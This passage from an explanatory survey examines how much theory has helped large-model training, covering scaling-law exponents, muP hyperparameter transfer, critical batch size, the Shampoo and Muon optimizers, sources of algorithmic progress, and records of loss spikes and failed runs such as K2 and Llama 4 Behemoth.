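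Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) offered an answer in September in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Transformers also use softmax in attention, to decide which earlier tokens to draw on, and the scores in some attention layers kept growing at about the predicted rate. The team then trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's final scores directly, bypassing the last softmax, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3. This is a real test of the mechanism, but it comes from the same group and places the cause in a different part of the network than they first proposed.

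The full formula adds the effects of width, m, and depth, ℓ:

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + E

E is the loss due to the randomness of text, and a, b and c are coefficients. The depth term assumes that many layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging. If depth grows in proportion to width m, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so the loss due to size falls as N^(−1/3). Dividing compute C equally between size and data then makes that loss fall as C^(−1/6).

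Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, reconstructed Chinchilla data and a third family, Farseer, and found good agreement. These fits are weaker evidence than the derivation of the exponent for training, because Pythia covers a narrow range of widths and depths and the team excluded models they considered undertrained.

Other results count against the formula. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, most of the exponents for data were between 0.3 and 0.6. In their own small models, the exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to 0.5 when they replaced the standard parameterization with muP, the rule for transferring settings between sizes. On the universality view, such a change should affect only a coefficient, though they call this evidence preliminary.

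Adding the terms together may also be too simple. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also adds separate terms for size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that it makes systematic errors for models trained on very little or very much data for their size. A formula that lets size and data interact was more accurate for 76% of the models. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to be minor in large, well-trained models.

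### Where the two theories conflict

According to Cagnetta and colleagues, each body of text has its own exponent for data, while Liu and Gore expect about 1/3 for all of them. With eight times as much training text, the reducible loss should fall by 32% on TinyStories and 25% on WikiText under the first theory, and by 50% on both under the second.

Part of the conflict may come from how each side fits its curves. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that Cagnetta and colleagues' data analysis ignores the irreducible loss, as Kaplan and colleagues' analysis did. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can make an exponent look less than half its true size. If the true exponent were 1/3 and half of the loss were reducible, the slope on a log-log plot of the total loss would be only about 0.17, in the middle of the range Cagnetta and colleagues report.

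Despite this objection, the link between γ and the slope of the learning curve could still hold, because leaving out the constant lowers both measured values by about the same proportion. With the constant included, the exponent would be larger than 0.185 or 0.141 and might still differ between texts.

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharper, softmax becomes the bottleneck, and the exponent rises to 1/3. The TinyStories results don't show this steepening. With 12 datasets instead of the 5 smallest, the fitted exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175. But a limited context or an ignored constant would also flatten the curve, so the results don't rule out their suggestion.

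The two sides also measure different things. Cagnetta and colleagues ask how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text, while Liu and Gore ask how fast it falls during training. An experiment to decide between them would need to vary the amount of text and the number of training steps independently.

In one part, researchers would train the same model, in a single pass, on several large collections of text with clearly different values of γ/(2β). The runs would need to be long enough for predictions to become sharp, and the fits would need to include the irreducible loss. If the exponents followed γ/(2β), universality would be wrong for data. If they were all near 1/3 and only the heights of the curves differed, the statistics of the text would matter much less than Cagnetta and colleagues think.

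The other part would keep the text fixed and add training steps. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the loss should level off, because extra passes can't reveal links that the sample is too small to show. Liu and Gore expect further steps to help even with repeated text, if it is varied enough. Experimenters would have to keep the model from memorizing the text, because memorization could also stop the improvement.

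Both parts depend on fitting exponents accurately, which is difficult. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a 2026 text, warns that the exponents may not be universal and that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits with too little freedom.

### Have these theories changed a training decision?

The theories have produced advice, but the papers proposing them don't describe any developer who trained a large model differently because of it. Developers disclose little about such choices, so one may have followed the advice without saying so.

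Liu and colleagues, who give the most specific advice, recommend avoiding strong weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. They reason that a model needs large scores to make confident predictions. They also suggest designing optimizers that are better at changing the direction of the parameters than their size.

Liu and Gore's formula also gives a best shape for a model, which for Chinchilla is a width about 64 times the number of layers. Existing models were already close to this, probably because engineers had tried different shapes. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, so the exact value hardly matters. The formula for dividing compute between model size and data is also of limited use, because it needs coefficients fitted to finished training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already used such runs to find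 the best division directly. The theory would save developers more work if they could use it to calculate the coefficients before training.

Better curve fitting has had clearer practical benefits so far. Videau and colleagues report that their formula, combined with a more selective choice of small experiments, gives accurate forecasts with about a tenth of the compute. Barkeshli and colleagues almost halved the forecast error on held-out models by replacing the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network, which predicts the loss without explaining it.

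The dispute could still matter for expensive decisions, because the two theories imply different ways to get a better exponent. If the exponent depends on the statistics of the text, developers should look for data with more favourable statistics, or for a design that learns links between distant parts of a text from fewer examples. If it depends on softmax, they should change the network, for instance so that it doesn't have to choose among the whole vocabulary at once or focus its attention so sharply.

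## Has theory helped anyone train a large model?

Theorists who study scaling laws have not visibly changed how anyone trains a large model. Theorists have a stronger claim to have helped with a more mundane task, choosing hyperparameters. Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", but name the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones as an early exception.

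The best-known way to tune a large model by experimenting on a small one is muP, a rule that came out of work on infinitely wide networks. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used it to tune a version of GPT-3 with experiments on a model 168 times smaller.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A network's width, n, is the number of units in each layer. A hidden unit multiplies each of the n values it receives by a weight and adds the results. Engineers usually start with random weights of typical size 1/√n. Positive and negative terms then mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 1 at any width.

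Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. If a unit has n inputs with values of about 1, one step changes its sum by about nη. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 at a width of 256 but 8.2 at a width of 8,192, which would swamp what the unit computed before.

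To keep the change the same at every width, engineers can use

learning rate = constant × n^c

with c = −1 for these weights. But they can't simply lower one learning rate for the whole network. The embedding table involves no sum over n inputs. A step changes each number in it by about η at any width, so its weights need c = 0. If engineers divide every learning rate by n, the embedding of a very wide network hardly learns.

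### How the infinite-width limit fixes the exponents

Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified the ways starting weights and learning rates can change with a network's width. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) recounts that they picked out the one in which training updates the weights as much as possible without anything diverging as the width goes to infinity.

A tiny network shows how this requirement determines the exponents. Let its output be (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x, where the u's are the first layer's weights and the v's are the second layer's. Under the usual settings, each u starts with a size of about 1 and each v with a size of about 1/√n. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds g·u to each v and g·v to each u, where g is a number that depends on the error and the input. The sum in brackets becomes

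Σvu + gΣu² + gΣv² + g²Σuv

Since Σu² is about n, training the second layer changes the output by about gn, which grows without bound as the network gets wider. Σv² is about 1, so training the first layer changes the output by only about g. Dividing both learning rates by n keeps the second layer's effect at about g but reduces the first layer's to about g/n, which approaches zero as the network gets wider.

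The solution is to start each v at a size of about 1/n and use a learning rate of 1/n for the v's and n for the u's. The second layer then contributes (g/n) × n = g. The first contributes gn × Σv², which is also g because Σv² is now about 1/n. Both layers therefore keep learning at any width. The same reasoning gives the exponents for larger networks.

| Weights | Typical starting size in muP | c for gradient descent | c for Adam |
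|---|---|---|---|
| Input, including the embedding | Constant | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 1/n | −1 | −1 |

Under the usual settings, c is 0 everywhere and the output weights start at 1/√n. Adam's exponents differ from those for gradient descent because Adam removes the effect of width on gradient size.

muP also changes attention, in which a transformer compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them term by term and adding the results. The standard design divides the total by √d, which is right if the lists are unrelated. Training makes them correlated, so muP divides by d.

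### Tuning GPT-3 on a small stand-in

To use muP, an engineer sets up the large model by these rules, tunes a narrow version of it and copies the best settings across. Yang and colleagues did this for the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Their narrow version had about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, whereas testing even one alternative at full size would have taken about as much as the pretraining itself.

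| Model | Loss on held-out text | HellaSwag, no examples given | LAMBADA, several examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters, tuned with muP | 1.98 | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| 6.7 billion, retrained with the original settings | 2.03 | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| 6.7 billion, as published | not comparable | 67.4% | 79.1% |
| 13 billion, as published | not comparable | 70.9% | 81.3% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a description, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage. Yang and colleagues judged their model comparable, across the full set of tests, to the published one with twice as many parameters, although it did worse on some tests, such as LAMBADA with examples in the prompt. Lowering the loss from 2.03 to 1.98 would otherwise take about 1.6 times the compute, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

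Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with muP. The retrained model was supposed to represent word positions the same way as the muP model, but it used an older method by mistake. The muP run also kept diverging until the team stored its numbers more precisely, and they lacked the resources to repeat the comparison run at the same precision.

A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is more convincing because it held the compute for tuning fixed. That compute allowed 64 trials on a quarter-width model or 5 on the full one. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger among the lowest-scoring searches. The bottom quarter scored 33.62 or lower with direct tuning and 35.27 or lower with muP. When the team copied settings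 from the small model without muP, training diverged.

Theorists derived the rule, but the theory doesn't fully explain its success, and engineers trust it because of experiments. The method is useful only if the small network's best settings match the large one's even though the small network performs much worse. Yang and colleagues called it a puzzle that the best settings converge so much sooner than performance as networks get wider. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits the first formal proof of transfer across width to a 2026 paper by Hayou, and that proof covers only linear networks.

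### What later tests found

muP has turned out to be less complete than the 2022 results suggested. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, changed its ingredients separately to see which mattered. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, nearly all the advantage over the usual settings came from giving the embedding a higher learning rate. Under the usual settings, the embedding's rate was a bottleneck that made training unstable. Raising it in proportion to the width made training much smoother and improved transfer.

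This supports Chan's complaint that people could have found such rules by experiment, since one change gives most of the benefit. But Yang and colleagues had already used the theory to find that embeddings learn too slowly under the usual settings.

The argument for c = −1 assumes that the changes made in training line up with a unit's inputs. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, a large experimental study in 2024 questioned muP's assumptions about this alignment and arrived at different rules that worked at least as well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to make it last. Yang and colleagues had warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting, including weight decay, would not transfer well. *Scaling laws for amplitude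 surrogates*, a 2026 physics paper, reports a clear instability in its largest networks when they used a learning rate carried over from smaller ones.

Training settings transfer less reliably to deeper models than to wider ones. In the 2022 experiments, they transferred to deeper transformers only with one arrangement of the layers, and even then the best size for the starting weights did not transfer well. Researchers later developed rules for depth, including a set called CompleteP, but *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* reports continuing disagreement about when transfer across depth works.

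Each new network design may also need its own derivation. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several parts of the attention mechanism share some weights. It also rederives the CompleteP rules for depth and weight decay from a limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

Some developers say they use muP. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, reports carrying settings from 30 million parameters to 1 billion, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with little adjustment. For stability, the team still set the learning rate of the middle layers to a tenth of the basic muP value. In 2023, Cerebras, a chip company with researchers on the *GQA-μP* team, released versions of its Cerebras-GPT language models trained with muP. OpenAI researchers helped write the 2022 paper, and muP is meant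 to provide the kind of predictable training that the GPT-4 forecast relied on, but OpenAI has not said which methods it used.

Developers can also do without a theory of width by finding the best learning rate at several small model sizes, fitting a power law and extrapolating to the full size. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) calls this approach common and argues that developers should transfer an effective learning rate, which also depends on weight decay. Both methods avoid a search at full size, so muP should be judged by how much it saves compared with a fitted curve, rather than with guessing.

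### The critical batch size

Engineers also choose the batch size, the number of examples per update. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and lets more processors work at once, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. Yang and colleagues recount that one early rule raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and another in proportion to its square root. In later experiments, neither rule held across different models and datasets.

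In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI derived a better one. The idea is easiest to see with one parameter. Let the true slope of the loss be G and its curvature h, and let σ² be the variance of the slope from one example to another. The average over a batch of B examples then has a variance of σ²/B. A step with learning rate η changes the loss, on average, by

−ηG² + ½hη²(G² + σ²/B)

The first term is the progress from going downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. The best learning rate is

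η = (1/h) / (1 + b/B), where b = σ²/G²

With that learning rate, one step with a batch of size B makes 1/(1 + b/B) times the progress that a noise-free gradient would. A batch of size b gives half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large gives 91%, so it uses ten times as many examples for less than twice the progress. The critical batch size is the size around which these diminishing returns start.

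Engineers already knew that very large batches were wasteful, but the theorists replaced conflicting rules of thumb with a quantity that engineers could measure. OpenAI soon used it on a large model, reporting in 2020 that it had measured the noise in the gradient during GPT-3's training to guide its choice of batch size. OpenAI had to measure the noise because the formula doesn't predict b for a new model or task. This work is close to the "simple experiments, simple theorems" that Rahimi wanted.

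### Shampoo and Muon

Simon and colleagues also list theoretically motivated optimizers among theory's practical benefits. Two of the best known, Shampoo and Muon, are based on the observation that Adam adjusts every weight separately, although the weights in a layer form a matrix and act together.

A gradient matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the gradient's strength along each of them. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the network also learns from the weaker one. To a first approximation, this update lowers the loss fastest for a given limit on how much an update can stretch any input. Chickering and colleagues build their version of muP on limits of the same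 kind.

With Shampoo, theory came first. Researchers at Google published it in 2018 with a proof that it converges on convex losses, a guarantee that does not extend to deep networks. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices calculated from all the gradients so far:

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

where L is the running total of GGᵀ and R is the running total of GᵀG. If one uses only the latest gradient instead of the running totals, the strengths cancel and the update becomes UVᵀ, the same as Muon's.

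Muon came from both theory and experiment. Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024 and developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The idea of equalizing the strengths came from earlier mathematical work, but engineers chose Muon because it performed well in the contest. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

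### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

These examples show that theory has helped, but not how much it mattered compared with everything else. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, though another researcher has argued that this estimate may be about ten times too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down the total gain.

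Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern improvements from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes helped only a little. A newer way of representing word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, by 1.17. Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it cut compute by a factor of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent cut it by 1.67. Four changes that would have given a gain of 3.55 if their factors had multiplied gave only 1.33 together.

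They found much larger gains when they compared how different designs scale. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093, compared with −0.067 for the LSTM, so its advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The breakdown below extends these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. Because gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain, so two tenfold gains would each count for half.

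| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the 22,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 59% |
| From that rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 13% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19% |

Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens may explain most of the last row. Gundlach and colleagues left them out because the published estimates, up to 3 for data and 1.68 for tokens, were too uncertain.

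The other figures are uncertain too. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated its curve to compute budgets tens of thousands of times larger. The team can account for a total of 3,360, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers that to 485 or raises it to 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. The finding that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the measured gain is more robust, since it held throughout these checks.

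*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes algorithmic progress as largely biased towards large scales, and cites a 2025 paper as showing this conclusively. That paper's results depend on too long an extrapolation to be conclusive. If the pattern is right, though, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from a few ideas whose benefits grew as budgets rose.

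### Shared data, shared code and contests

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits the progress to three research practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun at once, and competing on public tasks with a single score. A researcher can copy the leading method within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. When thousands of people do this, good ideas spread quickly even if nobody can explain why they work.

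Donoho argues that all three practices are necessary. Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations had public data and a leaderboard but did not require teams to share their code, so others could not easily build on it. He admits that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept that a whole field could rest on contests and reproducible computations, with few theorems.

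*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this works so well in AI partly because researchers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it. In medicine, practical and ethical limits rule out such rapid trial and error. AI researchers can therefore keep improving their results without a mature theory, and their understanding falls behind.

Donoho goes further and suggests that other methods might have done as well as deep learning if they had received the same money and attention, and that progress would have continued without the transformer. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, in which one design change accounts for more than half of the gain. He could reply that the contests would have produced another design that scaled equally well, but there is no way to test this.

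He was also sceptical of scale. In 2023 he called scaling a speculative bet that had succeeded by luck, and said it was unlikely to succeed as well over the next decade because training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold. Developers have kept raising their budgets since then, and their models have kept improving, so the evidence from the first three years is against his prediction. His account of shared work also fits the leading companies less well than the field in the 2010s, because many of them now keep their data and code private, which he himself complained about.

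Donoho does defend mathematics against Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". His example is the fast Fourier transform, which reduced a common calculation on n numbers from about n² operations to about n log n and made much of modern communications practical. That is a good argument for mathematical ideas in computing, but it doesn't show that anyone needed a theory of how networks learn.

### How much of the gain theory can claim

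How much theory contributed to the 22,000-fold gain depends on what counts as theory. If it means mathematics that predicts how networks train, its identifiable contribution is close to zero. Google's researchers developed the transformer by designing and testing networks, not by deriving it from a theory of learning. Adam's inventors published a convergence proof, but other researchers later found a mistake in it, and engineers kept using Adam because it worked.

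Simon and colleagues define theory more broadly and count scaling laws among its practical contributions. The Chinchilla correction, which is 13% of the total, would then count as a contribution of theory. But its 3.7-fold gain applies only to developers who had followed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many had.

The accounting also misses some of what theory contributed. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design before comparing them, by fitting a power law to small models rather than using muP. Their figures therefore hardly reflect methods that reduce the compute needed for tuning or make a run less likely to fail. They also leave out Muon, which appeared after the period studied. But even if muP accounted for all of the improvement in the GPT-3 model, that factor of 1.6 would be only about 5% of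 the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

Theory has contributed something, then, but its known contributions are small compared with those of experiment. They might have been larger if theorists could have predicted which designs would scale. The transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design could look worse than its rivals in small tests and overtake them later. Developers who rely on small experiments would discard such a design. Avoiding that mistake would require a theory that predicts a design's scaling exponent before the large run, and nobody has one yet.

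## What have unstable and failed training runs cost, and would theory have prevented them?

Developers have already paid for their largest training runs when those runs fail, whereas they never learn what a discarded design would have been worth. Rahimi warned in 2017 that deep learning was wasteful and fragile, but his examples didn't show how often training failed or how much the failures cost. Several developers have since published records of their large runs, and other failures have been reported in interviews and rumours.

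The most visible sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Many spikes last a few steps and do no harm, but others ruin the run unless engineers restart training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

### What the training logs record

Meta trained OPT-175B, its 2022 counterpart to GPT-3, on 992 processors over about two months. Its engineers reported that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged at times, and they recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

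The training loss of Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times, sometimes late in training, while the smaller PaLM models had no spikes. Engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. When they trained on the batches around a spike from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike, so the data caused spikes only when the network was in a particular state. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, later found in small models that skipping the batch that set off a spike only postponed the next one.

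The most detailed records come from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its training logs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. A monitoring program restarted training from a checkpoint only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and also passed a higher one. Restarts used extra compute, and narrow spikes in the loss often corrected themselves, but wide ones sometimes hurt the model's performance on tests. The vast majority of the spikes came in the first 40% of training.

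*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports every spike in the training of six more models, including spikes on branches the team later discarded. It defines a spike as a loss more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

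| Model (parameters) | Training steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
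| 375 billion, mixture of experts, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The deepest rollback of the largest model discarded about 142 billion tokens, just under 1% of the run. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2% of its run in one rollback. Losses of this size are expensive at commercial scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, and 1% of that would be $50 million. But that budget covers all of OpenAI's experiments, so losing 1% of a single run would cost less, and it is far less serious than losing the whole run.

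Some spikes also recurred after restarts. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run went back to step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. The run got past this point only after going back to step 196,000. The problem reappeared near step 200,520, where the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before the engineers went back further. Each attempt lost only about 20 steps, for a total of under 1,000, but someone had to notice the loop and decide how far to go back.

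The logs also show that instability was hard to predict. The size of the gradient did not rise measurably until the last ten steps before a spike, and that rise may have been part of the spike itself. Model size was not a reliable guide to stability either. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same text in the same order with the same general recipe, yet the smaller one needed more than three times as many rollbacks.

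### Faults in code and design

A spike at least tells engineers that something is wrong. Faults in the code or the design can be much harder to notice.

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release in February 2025, and members of the team discussed the training run publicly that April. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary with quotations, the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team spent a year preparing and did large trial runs to reduce risk, but still started training with many unresolved problems. New hardware failed often in the early months.

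One bug crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, the real one got the fewest votes. It was in a function that adds up a list of numbers in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, and it affected code that few other users ran. Rahimi's TensorFlow examples, eight years earlier, also involved trouble with adding up numbers. The fix also cured several problems that had looked unrelated. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum and describes the results as silent errors, although the speakers talked about crashes.

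GPT-4.5 disappointed many people as a product, though its training run did not fail. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow recalls that OpenAI's own launch video showed small gains over the earlier GPT-4o and worse performance than o3-mini, a model 50 times cheaper. A month and a half after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. The team, however, said that people had liked the model more than expected, and it thought scaling laws would hold for a long time.

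The team also said that data, rather than compute, now limited the best models it could produce. The speakers hoped to get more out of the text they had by combining many improvements of 10% or 20%. Four gains of 20% would roughly double what a model learns from each token if they multiplied, but the small experiments on algorithmic progress suggest that they often don't.

Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, is probably the most expensive publicly known failure. *Llama 4*, a technical writer's notes, says that the model has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token, and that Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 processors. By the usual formula, that training took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 90 times as many as DeepMind used for Gopher.

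*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, blames several of Meta's decisions. Meta used chunked attention, which divides text into blocks and, in most layers, lets a token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. This saves memory but makes it hard for the model to follow an argument across blocks, and the analysts believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem. Meta also changed its source of web data partway through the run, before testing the cleaning process at that scale. It added some design features without ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one feature at a time to measure its effect.

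They also blame the way Meta assigned tokens to experts. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts that suit it best, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. Behemoth started with expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens that suit it best. This balances the load, but whether an expert takes a token can depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the finished model is generating text. They think Meta's switch to token choice during the run produced a clearly worse model than using token choice throughout would have.

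This is SemiAnalysis's view, not Meta's account. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes press reports in which unnamed people say that Meta adopted a mixture of experts for Llama 4 after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although some Meta employees objected. If so, a competitor's results influenced the decision more than Meta's own experiments did. The work on Behemoth wasn't entirely wasted, because Meta used the model's outputs to train two smaller models that it did release.

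*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (May 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, collects similar stories from a conversation with an unnamed source. Patel repeats a rumour that expert-choice routing spoiled Llama 4, and another that Google's Gemini 2 Pro was harmed because its experts, once full, dropped some tokens. He also reports that OpenAI lost time on the original GPT-4 because it added up gradients from many processors in a 16-bit number format.

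In the number format from that last story, the gaps between values widen as numbers get larger, and above 2,048 the format can represent only every second whole number. A program that adds 1 ten thousand times gets stuck at 2,048, about a fifth of the right answer. (The notes give 1,024, which is too low.) Random errors tend to average out over a long run, but errors in the same direction accumulate. Patel's source expected new faults of this kind at every larger scale.

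All of these stories are second-hand, and the sources used here include no confirmation from the companies. The same caution applies to the claim by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that GPT-4.5's early experiments misled OpenAI. OpenAI measures its models' progress by testing them on its private code, as it did for the GPT-4 forecast. Patel and colleagues say the team found partway through that people had copied parts of this code from public sources, so some of the apparent improvement was memorization.

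### How a run becomes unstable

Theorists have had more success with the dynamics of training. Near a minimum of the loss, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small error by

1 − ηλ

where λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. The simple bowl (θ − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so training there is stable only with a learning rate below 1, which is why 1.1 failed.

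A bowl has one minimum and one curvature. Networks have many minima, and some are steeper than others. A loss with two parameters is enough to show what follows:

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss, but the curvature in the steepest direction, w₁² + w₂², differs from pair to pair. With a learning rate of 0.25, the curvature limit for stable training is 2/0.25 = 8.

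| Minimum (w₁, w₂) | Curvature | Learning rate × curvature | What one step does to a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | Halves it |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.1 | 2.28 | Reverses it and makes it 28% larger |

Training can't settle at (3, 1/3), however close it starts. From (3, 0.34) the loss is only 0.0002, but it climbs to 0.37 by the seventeenth step as the weights bounce from side to side across the valley. The bouncing also moves them along the valley to a flatter part, where they settle near (2.56, 0.39). The curvature there is about 6.7, and the loss falls back to zero. On a graph this looks like a loss spike that recovers by itself.

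In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that when real networks are trained with plain gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. This was surprising because textbook guarantees require the curvature to stay below that limit.

The theory suggests why a run becomes more stable as its learning rate falls, since a smaller η raises the limit. In *K2-Horizon*, the smallest of the six models was the only one whose learning rate fell throughout pretraining, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. For the runs at a constant rate, the share was between 43% and 67%. The K2 team suspects that the constant rate made the spikes continue, but it didn't train the same model under both schedules.

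A run can cross the limit without failing, though. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η. The curvature along the direction in which training moved equaled 2/η, and the run did not diverge. An engineer who stopped training whenever the largest curvature passed the limit would stop some healthy runs.

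The Adam optimizer can also cause spikes, because it adjusts slowly when gradients suddenly grow. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, which normally keeps each step close to the learning rate. The average of the squares usually gives more weight to older gradients, so it responds more slowly. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. If the average of the squares keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, the tenth update after the jump is 4.9 times the normal size. If it keeps 95%, the update is only 1.1 times the normal size. *K2-V2* mentions this lag as a common cause of spikes. The K2 team used the 95% setting for all the models in *K2-Horizon*, but they still had hundreds of spikes.

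Another cause is growth in the scores, or logits, that softmax turns into probabilities. In attention, a score that exceeds another by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight, but a difference of 20 gives it almost 500 million times the weight. Attention then depends on a single token, and a small change in the network can abruptly switch attention to a different token.

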